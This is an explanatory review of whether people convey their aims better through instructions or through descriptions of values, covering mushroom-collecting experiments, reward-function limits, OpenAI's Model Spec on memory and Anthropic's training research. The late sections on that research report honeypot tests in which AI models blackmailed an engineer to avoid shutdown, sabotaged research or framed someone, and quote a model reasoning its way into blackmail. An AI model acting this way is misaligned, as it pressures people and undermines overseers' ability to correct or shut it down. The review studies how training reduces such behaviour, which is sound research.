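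Amin and colleagues tested this on four tasks with more than 50 new objects, measuring how often the robot correctly predicted which of two paths the person would prefer. The method did 20 percent better than the next best one on the two harder tasks, packing a bag and putting things in a drawer, and 7 percent better on the two easier tasks. The alternatives included matching objects by appearance, which confuses a broomstick with a paintbrush, and by name, which confuses a toothbrush with a paintbrush.

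In effect, the language model writes the description the person didn't give. It can get this wrong because the same object can fit more than one group. A metal paintbrush belongs with a screwdriver if the person is packing metal things, but with a wooden pencil if they are packing art supplies. Amin and colleagues note that the language model sometimes chooses too broad or too narrow a category, and that the system cannot yet detect when a choice is uncertain. They suggest that a future version could ask the person.

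## When is an instruction better than a description?

A robot told to pack this paintbrush can do so without knowing whether the owner is packing art supplies or metal things. This advantage of instructions has so far looked small and mostly limited to listeners with a single choice to make. But most of the results that favour descriptions come from a setting with three options per patch, features that both people can see, no planning, and values that the guide can look up in a table. Changing any of these can make instructions more useful, although the evidence is much stronger for some changes than for others.

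### When there are many options

In further simulations, Sumers and colleagues varied the number of mushrooms at each patch and found that the simulated guide gave instructions more often when there were more mushrooms. "Take the spotted green one" picks out a single mushroom even when all nine kinds grow together, while a description of one feature often leaves the tourist with two or three mushrooms to choose from.

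Counting the possible patches shows how quickly this happens. The last two columns give the average reward at the patch in view for a guide who makes no mistakes.

| Mushrooms per patch | Patches where one description singles out the best | Reward with instructions | Reward with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 51% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 11% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

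Descriptions stop improving at a value of about 2 because the most useful description at that point is usually "green is good", and green mushrooms are worth 2 on average.

Larger patches also help instructions carry over to new patches, because the named mushroom is more likely to be there. With seven mushrooms per patch, "take the spotted green one" has a future reward of 2.25, compared with 1.98 for "green is worth +2". This effect depends on the world having only nine kinds of mushroom. If the number of kinds grew in proportion to patch size, a named mushroom would be no more likely to appear in the next patch.

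The first effect is more general, but it is partly due to the rule that a description can mention only one feature. If a guide could make two remarks, they could say that green is good and that spots are good, which would pick out the spotted green mushroom from all nine. An instruction also keeps its advantage only if the best option has a short name, and the best option in the collecting game didn't have one.

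### When the speaker and the listener see different things

A tourist who can't tell red from green will think "Green is worth +2" applies to both colours, and the mushrooms they choose on that basis will average about 1 instead of 2. The guide could still point to the best mushroom.

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, tested how well teaching works when the teacher and learner see different things. They used a version of the collecting game in which an object's shape determined whether it was good, worthless or bad, and its colour determined how good or bad it was. The learner saw shapes and colours but no values. Some teachers saw shapes, colours and values, while others saw only how many points each object was worth. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. The analysis covered 164 pairs and 111 people who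 played alone.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Chat, teacher sees shapes and colours | 100 |
| Chat, teacher sees only values | 59 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees shapes and colours | 98 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees only values | 105 |
| Alone, seeing shapes and colours | 59 |
| Alone, seeing the values | 168 |

Hiding the shapes and colours from teachers who used chat lowered their learners' scores by 41 points, to no better than those of people with no teacher. It didn't make demonstrations less effective, because a teacher can collect the most valuable objects without knowing what they look like to the learner.

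Demonstrations resemble instructions in that both point to particular behaviour and leave the reasons out, so this experiment compares instructions with descriptions only indirectly. Chat teachers who couldn't see the features often pointed in words instead, with remarks such as "top left corner is the best". These remarks are more like instructions than a replayed round is, and on the whole they didn't help. They came after the round was over, so the learner couldn't act on them, and matching "the first one" to an object already collected takes effort. The result therefore supports showing people what to do more than telling them. A spoken instruction that names an object by colour or texture also requires both people to perceive that feature, and "the one on the left" avoids this only for the patch in view.

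Language had an advantage over demonstration in this game. Pink circles were the most valuable objects for half of the pairs. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to learn only that circles are good, while those whose teachers could describe the features learned the combination of color and shape.

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, examined that difference more closely. In its first experiment, 416 people played in pairs. Objects differed in colour, shape and fill, which made eight kinds, each worth +1 or −1. The researchers varied how complicated the rule for these values was. In the simplest version, one feature determined an object's value, while harder versions needed rules such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". At the end, the learner had to say which of the eight kinds were good.

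Chat taught the rules better than demonstration, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complicated. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.045).

The second experiment, with 568 people, again hid the features from some teachers. For the simplest rule, learners in every condition usually worked out what was good eventually, although those with chat teachers who couldn't see the features scored less along the way. For harder rules, hiding the features badly damaged teaching by chat but not by demonstration. Three quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score. With the harder rule, teachers found demonstrating easy, but their learners found the demonstrations difficult to interpret. Instructions are probably also easy to give and difficult to interpret, because the guide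 only has to name a mushroom, while the tourist has to work out why the guide chose it.

In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) looked for the same trade-off in small neural networks that started with no language. A teacher network and a student network learned to communicate about the values of colours and shapes, either by inventing messages or by choosing examples. Examples worked better with three colours and three shapes, but messages worked better with more. The advantage of examples in the smaller case may have more to do with how the networks were trained than with how well examples teach. With three of each, there are only 36 possible sets of values, and the networks that used messages did well on the sets they had trained on but worse on new ones.

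### When knowing what is good isn't enough

The mushroom tourist can reach any option in one step. Suppose instead that spotted green mushrooms grow only at the end of a path with four forks, and every wrong turn leads to a bare hillside. A tourist who knows what these mushrooms are worth, but not the way, has one chance in 16 of guessing the route, so the trip earns 3/16, or about 0.19, on average. A tourist told "left, right, right, left" gets the full 3 without knowing what is at the end.

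The guide could also solve this problem with a different kind of description. "The left fork follows the stream" describes how the world works, and a tourist with a complete map can combine it with what they know about values. Sumers and colleagues call such remarks transition descriptions, and mention them as one kind of language that a model of longer tasks might include. A map is more useful than a list of turns if the tourist later starts from somewhere else or finds a bridge closed. So when a listener doesn't know the way, the speaker has a reason to say more than what is valuable, but doesn't have to give an instruction.

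The case for instructions is stronger when the listener has all the facts but still can't work out what to do. A chess beginner may know every rule and know that checkmate wins, which in principle is enough to find the best move. But "move your rook to the back row" will help much more in the current game. More facts about chess wouldn't help quickly, because the beginner needs practice at planning. A strong chess program, however, can choose good moves given only the description that its owner would like to win. On this view, the choice between an instruction and a description depends partly on who plans better, which the horizon H doesn't measure.

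An experiment in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives some indirect support. A simulated agent learned to cross a small grid with a flag worth +1 and a fire worth −1, slipping sideways in 35 percent of its moves. The researchers chose two very cautious ways of behaving near the fire and built a reward function that made exactly those two the best. The agent quickly learned one of them with this reward function, but its behaviour never quite matched either with the ordinary rewards for the flag and the fire.

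This shows that building knowledge of good behaviour into the reward can speed up learning. It doesn't show that the ordinary reward was worse for reaching the flag, because the researchers scored the agent by how closely it matched the two behaviours they had picked. They also had to know those behaviours in advance, as someone giving instructions must.

### When no simple reward function fits

Abel and colleagues' main result is that no Markov reward function can express certain aims. In a Markov reward function, the reward for an action depends on the present situation and what happens next, but not on anything that happened earlier.

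For example, suppose the tourist will visit two patches, each with one green and one red mushroom, and the guide is planning a dish that needs one of each colour. Write g₁ and r₁ for the rewards for taking green and red at the first patch, and g₂ and r₂ for the second. The guide needs both of the mixed baskets, worth g₁ + r₂ and r₁ + g₂, to beat both of the single-colour baskets, worth g₁ + g₂ and r₁ + r₂. But

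(g₁ + r₂) + (r₁ + g₂) = (g₁ + g₂) + (r₁ + r₂)

The two mixed baskets together are worth the same as the two single-colour baskets together, so no choice of the four numbers can make both mixed baskets better than both single-colour ones. Abel and colleagues prove this for an agent that faces two situations and should take each of two actions in exactly one of them. Their other example is "always move the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do.

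The guide can easily give an instruction for the dish, such as "take the green one here and the red one at the next patch". A reward function can also express that plan, by rewarding green at the first patch and red at the second, but it can't express that the opposite order would be just as good. This could matter if the first patch had no green mushrooms left, since a tourist who had heard only the plan wouldn't know to reverse it.

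Aims like this aren't rare in everyday life. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't yet been served. The usual remedy is to add memory to the description of the situation. If the situation includes the contents of the basket, the guide can say that a red mushroom is good when the basket holds only a green one. In ordinary speech, the guide can express the same aim by saying "I want one of each", which is a description of what the guide values. So this limit applies to reward functions that depend only on the present mushroom, not to descriptions in general.

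Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences a Markov reward function can represent. Four of their five conditions are the standard ones for representing preferences by expected utility. Under the fifth, adding the same experience before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them but never reverse it. The dish breaks this condition because the guide prefers red to green after a green mushroom, but green to red after a red one.

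Bowling and colleagues discuss agents that should maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit, as when someone wants deliveries to be as fast as possible provided that fuel costs stay within budget on average. Such an aim can break independence, one of the four standard conditions, which says that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when the same third gamble is mixed into both. When it does, no reward function whose expected total is to be maximised can represent the aim, even one that takes the whole history into account.

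Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments. Under nearly all the settings they tried, some of those sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable behaviours became more different from one another. People's real aims are not random sets of behaviours, so this is weak evidence of how often those aims would lack a suitable reward function. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. This matters more for descriptions, because their main attraction is that they carry over from one environment to another.

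Sumers and colleagues suggest that following instructions may be best when preferences depend on history, though they didn't test it. The suggestion holds only for a listener who follows the instruction without inferring preferences from it. A pragmatic tourist who assumes that each mushroom's value depends only on its own features will hear "take the green one" and then "take the red one", and may conclude that the guide is careless or has no colour preference. The tourist relies on that assumption to learn from instructions, but it is false in this case, so learning from them makes things worse.

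### When people judge cases better than they state principles

Unlike the guides in the mushroom experiments, most people don't have a table of their own values. They may easily choose between two holidays but struggle to say how much extra sunshine is worth in hours of travel. To give an instruction, a speaker only has to make the choice, and the instruction reflects everything they took into account, including things they would never think to mention. If the guide passes over a mushroom because it smells rotten, the tourist benefits even if the guide never mentions the smell.

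The most direct evidence comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), which compared how well written prompts and observed choices conveyed people's preferences to AI. Choices did better, and as few as two matched the predictive value of a prompt. The gap arose largely because people struggled to put their preferences into words. It was widest among people whose choices showed Allais-type patterns, which break the independence condition. Their preferences don't fit a standard reward function, which may be why they found them hardest to state.

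An instruction is about as good evidence of values as a silent choice, so this result also favours instructions, unless the listener takes them literally. The choices were useful because they helped to predict other choices, and a literal listener doesn't use an instruction to make such predictions.

One psychological explanation of why stating principles is hard comes from Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgments. When asked for reasons, people rely partly on theories about what usually matters, and their answers are right when those theories are right. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) draws on this argument in examining how people's stated priorities relate to what they reward in AI responses. Someone who says "I chose this response because it was helpful" may accurately report how the response seemed without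 identifying the features that made it seem helpful. The paper predicts that stated priorities will match these perceived qualities better than the concrete features behind them.

If that is right, to give descriptions like "green is worth +2", people have to report what they are worst at reporting. A guide might sincerely say that tasty mushrooms are good, which is true but doesn't help a tourist who can't tell by looking which ones are tasty.

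### Does a more complete description help?

A speaker who leaves things out might do better by saying more. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) provide a way to check this in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. They took three simulated tasks (setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and controlling traffic), each with two true reward functions, and had a language model write two descriptions of each. One was a realistic description, meant to resemble what a careful person might write. The other was a full description, written by a model that could see the formula of the true reward function.

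The realistic and full descriptions differ mostly in precision. For one version of the pandemic task, the realistic description says "Public health is the priority, but not at any cost." The full description quantifies this tradeoff, equating one more percentage point of the population in critical condition with the strictest level of restrictions.

The researchers then had Gemini 3 turn each description into a reward function. It either wrote the function directly or used the description to judge pairs of imagined outcomes, and a program worked out the weights from those judgments. The scores measure how closely the resulting function's ranking of real outcomes matched the true reward function's ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

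| Task | Realistic, written directly | Full, written directly | Realistic, judging cases | Full, judging cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, health first | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost first | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed and safety | 0.27 | 0.17 | about 0 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed only | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Pandemic, simpler version | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

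When the model wrote the reward function directly, the full description did better than the realistic one on two of these tasks and worse on three. In the harder version of the pandemic task, which also penalised tightening the rules while infections were low, neither description led to a well-matched function. Each score averages only three runs, which sometimes varied widely, so the small differences mean little. But the results show no sign that leaving out the exact trade-offs was the main problem.

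In the insulin task, the health-first score was 0.16 with no description of the aims at all, so even the full description added almost nothing. The full description gave the exact trade-off between health risk and insulin, but not the curve relating blood sugar to risk, which appeared only as "a non-linear transformation." The missing curve may explain part of the failure, but it can't explain all of it, because the same description worked well when the model used it to judge cases.

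So judging cases can work better than stating principles, even for a language model working from one fixed text. The comparison doesn't isolate that difference, though, because the second method also began with a long structured exchange between two copies of the model about which features to measure. The study also didn't ask any people to describe anything. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open what kinds of description people can give, and Ellis and Huang's results suggest that people would find describing harder than the models did.

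These findings favour instructions as evidence of what people want, but they also make the choice between an instruction and a description a weaker clue to the speaker's horizon. A listener who relies on that clue assumes that speakers know which would serve them better. Ellis and Huang's participants misjudged how well the two methods worked and often chose the less accurate one. Some speakers will give a description because they overrate their ability to explain what they want.

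## How do language models learn from instructions and from stated values?

A language model can learn what people want during use or during training. During use, it reads their words in the current conversation or in notes saved from earlier ones, and the network's parameters don't change. During training, developers adjust those parameters using large amounts of text, and what the model learns affects every later conversation. The mushroom tourist, who hears one remark and acts on it, is more like a model in use. But developers also face the same choice as the guide, because they can train a model on examples of the right behaviour or on text about what matters and why.

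### Does a request hold once or from now on?

Suppose a user tells an assistant "book the JetBlue flight" and asks for another flight a month later. The assistant can look for JetBlue again, ignore the old request or ask. Say that applying a lasting preference is worth 1, that wrongly applying a one-off request costs 3, and that asking costs 0.25 in annoyance but always gets the right answer. If p is the chance that the user meant the request to last, the three options are worth

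Apply = p − 3(1 − p)  Ignore = 0  Ask = p − 0.25

We can get some values for p by inferring the guide's horizon and weights together in the mushroom world, if we assume that a guide with a long horizon intends a remark to last.

| What the assistant remembers | p | Apply | Ignore | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 21% | −2.16 | 0 | −0.04 |
| An instruction, from someone who usually plans far ahead | 63% | −0.48 | 0 | 0.38 |
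| A description | 99% | 0.96 | 0 | 0.74 |
| A description, where a mistake costs 30 | 99% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.74 |

The penalties are invented, but they show why no single rule suits every remembered remark. When a mistake has a penalty of 3, the assistant should apply a remark without asking only if it is at least 92 percent sure. If the penalty is high enough, it should ask even when it is almost certain.

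In October 2026, OpenAI added guidance on inferring what users want to its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should not save a request made in a particular context as a fixed preference unless the user says so. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, it should state its assumption or ask. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user before paying a bill if the payee's bank details have changed.

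These defaults are close to the best choices in the table, but they are stricter than the pragmatic listener. The listener updates its beliefs after each remark by an amount that depends on the wording and the situation, without classifying the remark as lasting or one-off. An assistant could do something similar by saving the request with its context. The note "likes JetBlue" leaves out the other flights on the list, and the user may have named the airline only to identify the flight.

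Unlike the tourist, an assistant also has to handle changes in what people want. The guide's feature weights stay fixed, so a remark about green mushrooms is as true next week as today. But a user may sincerely state a lasting preference and drop it a year later, or mention a plan that expires on a known date. In a post on ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI gives the example of a birthday party planned for next Saturday, which the assistant should treat as past from Sunday on.

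OpenAI uses three goals there to judge memory: keeping up with the passage of time, carrying useful context into later chats, and following preferences the user has stated, such as being vegetarian. It compares three generations of its memory system, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, on each goal. Vegetarianism is an easy case because people rarely adopt it for just one meal. None of the goals directly covers the opposite error, in which an assistant treats a single request as a lasting preference. An assistant that applied every remark forever could still do well at following stated preferences.

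A preference can also be real and lasting but inappropriate to use in a particular context. KIberblick describes another example from the Spec, in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy, even though the model's information is correct. The mushroom world has no such case, because a tourist who knows the guide's values can only do better by using them.

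### What does the Model Spec do with inferred values?

OpenAI's October revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also explains more generally that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The same argument supports describing people's values to models that work on long tasks.

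*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on two mistakes a model can make when interpreting instructions. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't anticipate. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its judgment for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to consider what the user might think after learning about a consequence they overlooked, and to mention that consequence. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. For example, if a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it.

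Under OpenAI's Model Spec, KIberblick reports, a preference inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level of authority. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the levels: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

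Following OpenAI's rule means giving up the reward that Milli and colleagues' agents gained by acting on a correct estimate of a person's values, but it protects users from a model that is missing some of the features they care about. Inferred values can still be used to fill gaps between instructions and to prompt a question when an instruction looks like a mistake.

The harm done by following the rule depends on how long each instruction lasts. Suppose a tourist has heard "take the spotted red one", has since learned that green mushrooms are better, and now finds a spotted red mushroom beside a solid green one. If the instruction still holds, the tourist must take the red one or ask. If it applied only to an earlier patch, the tourist is free to take the green one. An agent that treats every instruction as permanent will keep making the same mistake, as the literal agents did in Sumers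 and colleagues' simulations. The default of not treating one-off requests as standing preferences therefore also limits the harm that obedience can do.

A model can sometimes infer that a weaker rule is overridden, without an explicit instruction. In the February version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), some defaults could be overridden only by an explicit instruction, while others, called guidelines, could also be overridden by context, background knowledge or the user's history. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrode the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz finds this arrangement unchanged in the new version.

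*Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but that the company doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. OpenAI states the goal to help settle ambiguities in the rest of the document. In the mushroom world, the tourist learns what to maximise from a description of value, whereas OpenAI's statement only helps the model interpret its instructions.

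The Spec is better evidence of what OpenAI wants than of what its models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples give little help in hard cases. The example of the changed bank details seems open to this criticism, since almost any rule would lead the model to ask a question there. A harder case would be a user who has asked for short answers in four conversations out of five and now asks something complicated without mentioning length.

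### Showing a model what to do, or why

Developers have compared examples with principles more directly in training. In an early study from 2023, Kundu, Bai and colleagues compared two kinds of principle using constitutional AI, a method in which a model is trained on feedback from another model that judges answers by written principles. A single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", was enough to make the largest models mostly harmless, but longer lists of specific principles gave finer control over particular harms.

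Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared principles with examples in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with tests the company ran in 2025. Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment, meaning that a model acting on its own does something its developers would not want.

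Kutasov and colleagues trace Claude's failure to a gap in its safety training. Most of that training consisted of chats, while the dilemmas required the model to read email and use software tools. They think that because none of its training fitted, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Unlike the mushroom tourist, who picks at random when an instruction doesn't apply, a language model falls back on everything else it has read.

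The tests were honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. They covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of them, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them.

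They then made a second set from similar scenarios. While generating it, they gave the assistant extra instructions to think carefully, admit uncertainty, respect rules and leave final decisions to humans. They then trained the model on the better answers without those instructions. In one answer, the assistant refuses to alter performance data because that would falsify records, and decides to object to the unfair measure through proper channels.

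In a separate set of chats, called "difficult advice", a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. None of these chats put the AI itself in a dilemma. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of honeypot. Developers measure text in tokens, which are word fragments.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
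|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on ten thousand examples of the right decision made surprisingly little difference, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding reasons to the answers helped much more. The amount of data doesn't explain this, because the results were similar when they cut the sets they re-tested to exactly 8,000 transcripts. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of actions, because an assistant that objects through proper channels also behaves differently from one that merely ignores the temptation.

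The advice set achieved as much as the largest set of honeypots with a 28th of the text, even though the model was never the one facing the dilemma. It is tempting to conclude that advice carries over well because giving advice requires stating principles. But the way the researchers made the set suggests that a different ingredient mattered more. They followed six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, into short sections.
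2. Think of situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
5. Generate a first answer, with temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

Without the fourth step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 2 percent, which is within the margin of error of the full method's rate. Without the sixth, it was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. So advice on ethical problems helped little unless a model had carefully checked it against a written statement of values. This fits Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' finding that a written description often worked better when used to judge cases than when used to write a formula.

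### Did the training carry over?

A low score on the honeypots could mean that the model behaves well or only that it has learned to handle honeypots. To tell these apart, Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated audit that checks for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Training on scenarios like the honeypots didn't improve the audit results. Of the models they compared, including those trained on the small and large sets of honeypots, the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

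Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on the artificial honeypots and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, points out that training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less useful as a warning.

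The researchers also tried teaching values without conversations, by training models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. A language model had written both. The researchers then gave the models a small amount of ordinary chat training. *Claude's new constitution* describes the constitution as partly an attempt to help Claude understand why Anthropic shapes it the way it does. The stories could narrate how a character uses those reasons to reach a decision. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none targeted blackmail.

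A large, well-made set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which part of the stories mattered, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

A model could learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers compared models trained on different mixes of documents. Those that remembered the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. But even in Claude Opus 4.5, a gap remained between answers about what Claude thinks and answers about what "you" think. The models had learned what Claude is supposed to value more thoroughly than they had learned to answer as Claude.

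The researchers also tested whether later training would erase the effect. They gave four versions of a smaller model the same reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The three that had already trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage over the fourth throughout.

Variety in the training situations also helps on its own, apart from any principles. In another experiment, the researchers kept the users' harmful requests the same but made the background instructions more varied and added descriptions of software tools, which the model never needed. Scores on the honeypots improved slightly faster. Sets of principles and stories may therefore owe part of their success to being more varied than near-copies of one test.

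### Evidence that it sometimes doesn't

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less encouraging results from midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on general text and its later training as an assistant. Training a model at this stage on documents about AIs that behave badly made it behave worse in situations resembling the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about badly behaved ones.

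This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the benefit of its documents lasted through later training. The studies differ in their models, documents, later training and tests, and any of these could explain the disagreement. One plausible explanation is that Anthropic's documents explain one character's values in detail, which may teach a model more than general text about AIs behaving well or badly. Another is that this kind of training changes how models handle fictional dilemmas more than how they handle realistic tasks. Anthropic's broader audit is some evidence against the second explanation, but Anthropic ran the audit itself and it covered a limited list of problems.

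Both results could also be right, since Anthropic's experiments show only that some kinds of training carry over better than others on the tests it used. A method can do better on those tests than training on near-copies of them and still leave the model's behaviour unchanged in many other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, and note that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models.

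### How close is this to the mushroom world?

These results resemble the mushroom results. Examples of right actions helped mostly in situations like the examples, while text about values helped more widely. However, the experiments weren't designed to test the formal model, and they differ from it in ways that could themselves produce the same pattern.

The training sets don't separate instructions from descriptions. A transcript in which an assistant refuses to falsify records both demonstrates an action and explains it. The constitution combines general values with a requirement to follow Anthropic's more specific guidelines, so a document about it may contain rules as well as reasons. A guide in the mushroom experiments would similarly combine the two by saying "take the spotted red one, because spots are good and I try to avoid blue," but the experiments never included such a remark.

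The tourist forms beliefs about what the guide values from one utterance, but training on millions of tokens of documents may change a network without its forming any beliefs about Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues tried documents with several framings, including "Anthropic wants Claude to be like X" and "Empirically, Claude tends to be like X". Only the first describes what a speaker values. The second is a prediction about the listener, as if the guide had told the tourist "you are someone who picks green mushrooms". If such a statement works, it does so by changing the model's picture of its own character, a process that inverse reward design doesn't describe.

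In the formal model, reasons also help only by supplying information, as when "Green is worth +2" gives the tourist a number they lacked. But Claude had already read a great deal about blackmail and presumably knew that people disapprove of it. In one transcript from before it was trained on difficult advice, the model called its blackmail plan an ethical grey area and went ahead because its assigned goal seemed more important. After the training, it listed its options, rejected blackmail as a violation of its values and accepted being shut down as a legitimate decision by the company. The training seems to have changed how much weight the model gave to a consideration it already knew about. The formal model can't represent that kind of change, because a tourist who knows what green is worth always acts on that knowledge.

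### What would a direct test compare?

A direct test would need values that the model couldn't have already learned. Researchers could invent objects and features, choose a reward function, and train copies of one network on different statements about the same situations. One copy would get only instructions, another only descriptions, and a third instructions with reasons. A fourth would get wordless demonstrations of the choices named in the instructions. Unlike Anthropic's training sets, these would have the same number of statements and about the same amount of text.

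The researchers would then measure how much reward each copy earned in situations from its training and in new ones. In the mushroom world, a listener told to "take the spotted red one" earns least at later patches if it takes the words literally, more if it looks for the closest match, and most if it infers the guide's values. A network's score would therefore suggest which of these it was doing. The comparison with silent choices would show whether the network learned anything from the fact that somebody chose to speak.

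The test should also vary what else the speaker could have said. If half the training data came from speakers who could only give instructions, and half from speakers who could also give descriptions, a pragmatic listener should interpret the same instruction differently in the two halves. A network that responded the same way to both might still generalise well, but it wouldn't be reasoning about the speaker's choice of words.

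Researchers could test assistants with memory by stating the same preference as an instruction and as a description, each with "just this once", "from now on" or no mention of time. Later conversations would include some requests where the remark should apply and some where it shouldn't. The joint inference of the horizon predicts that, with no mention of time, the description should carry over more often than the instruction. The score would have to count both forgotten preferences and one-off requests applied where they weren't wanted.
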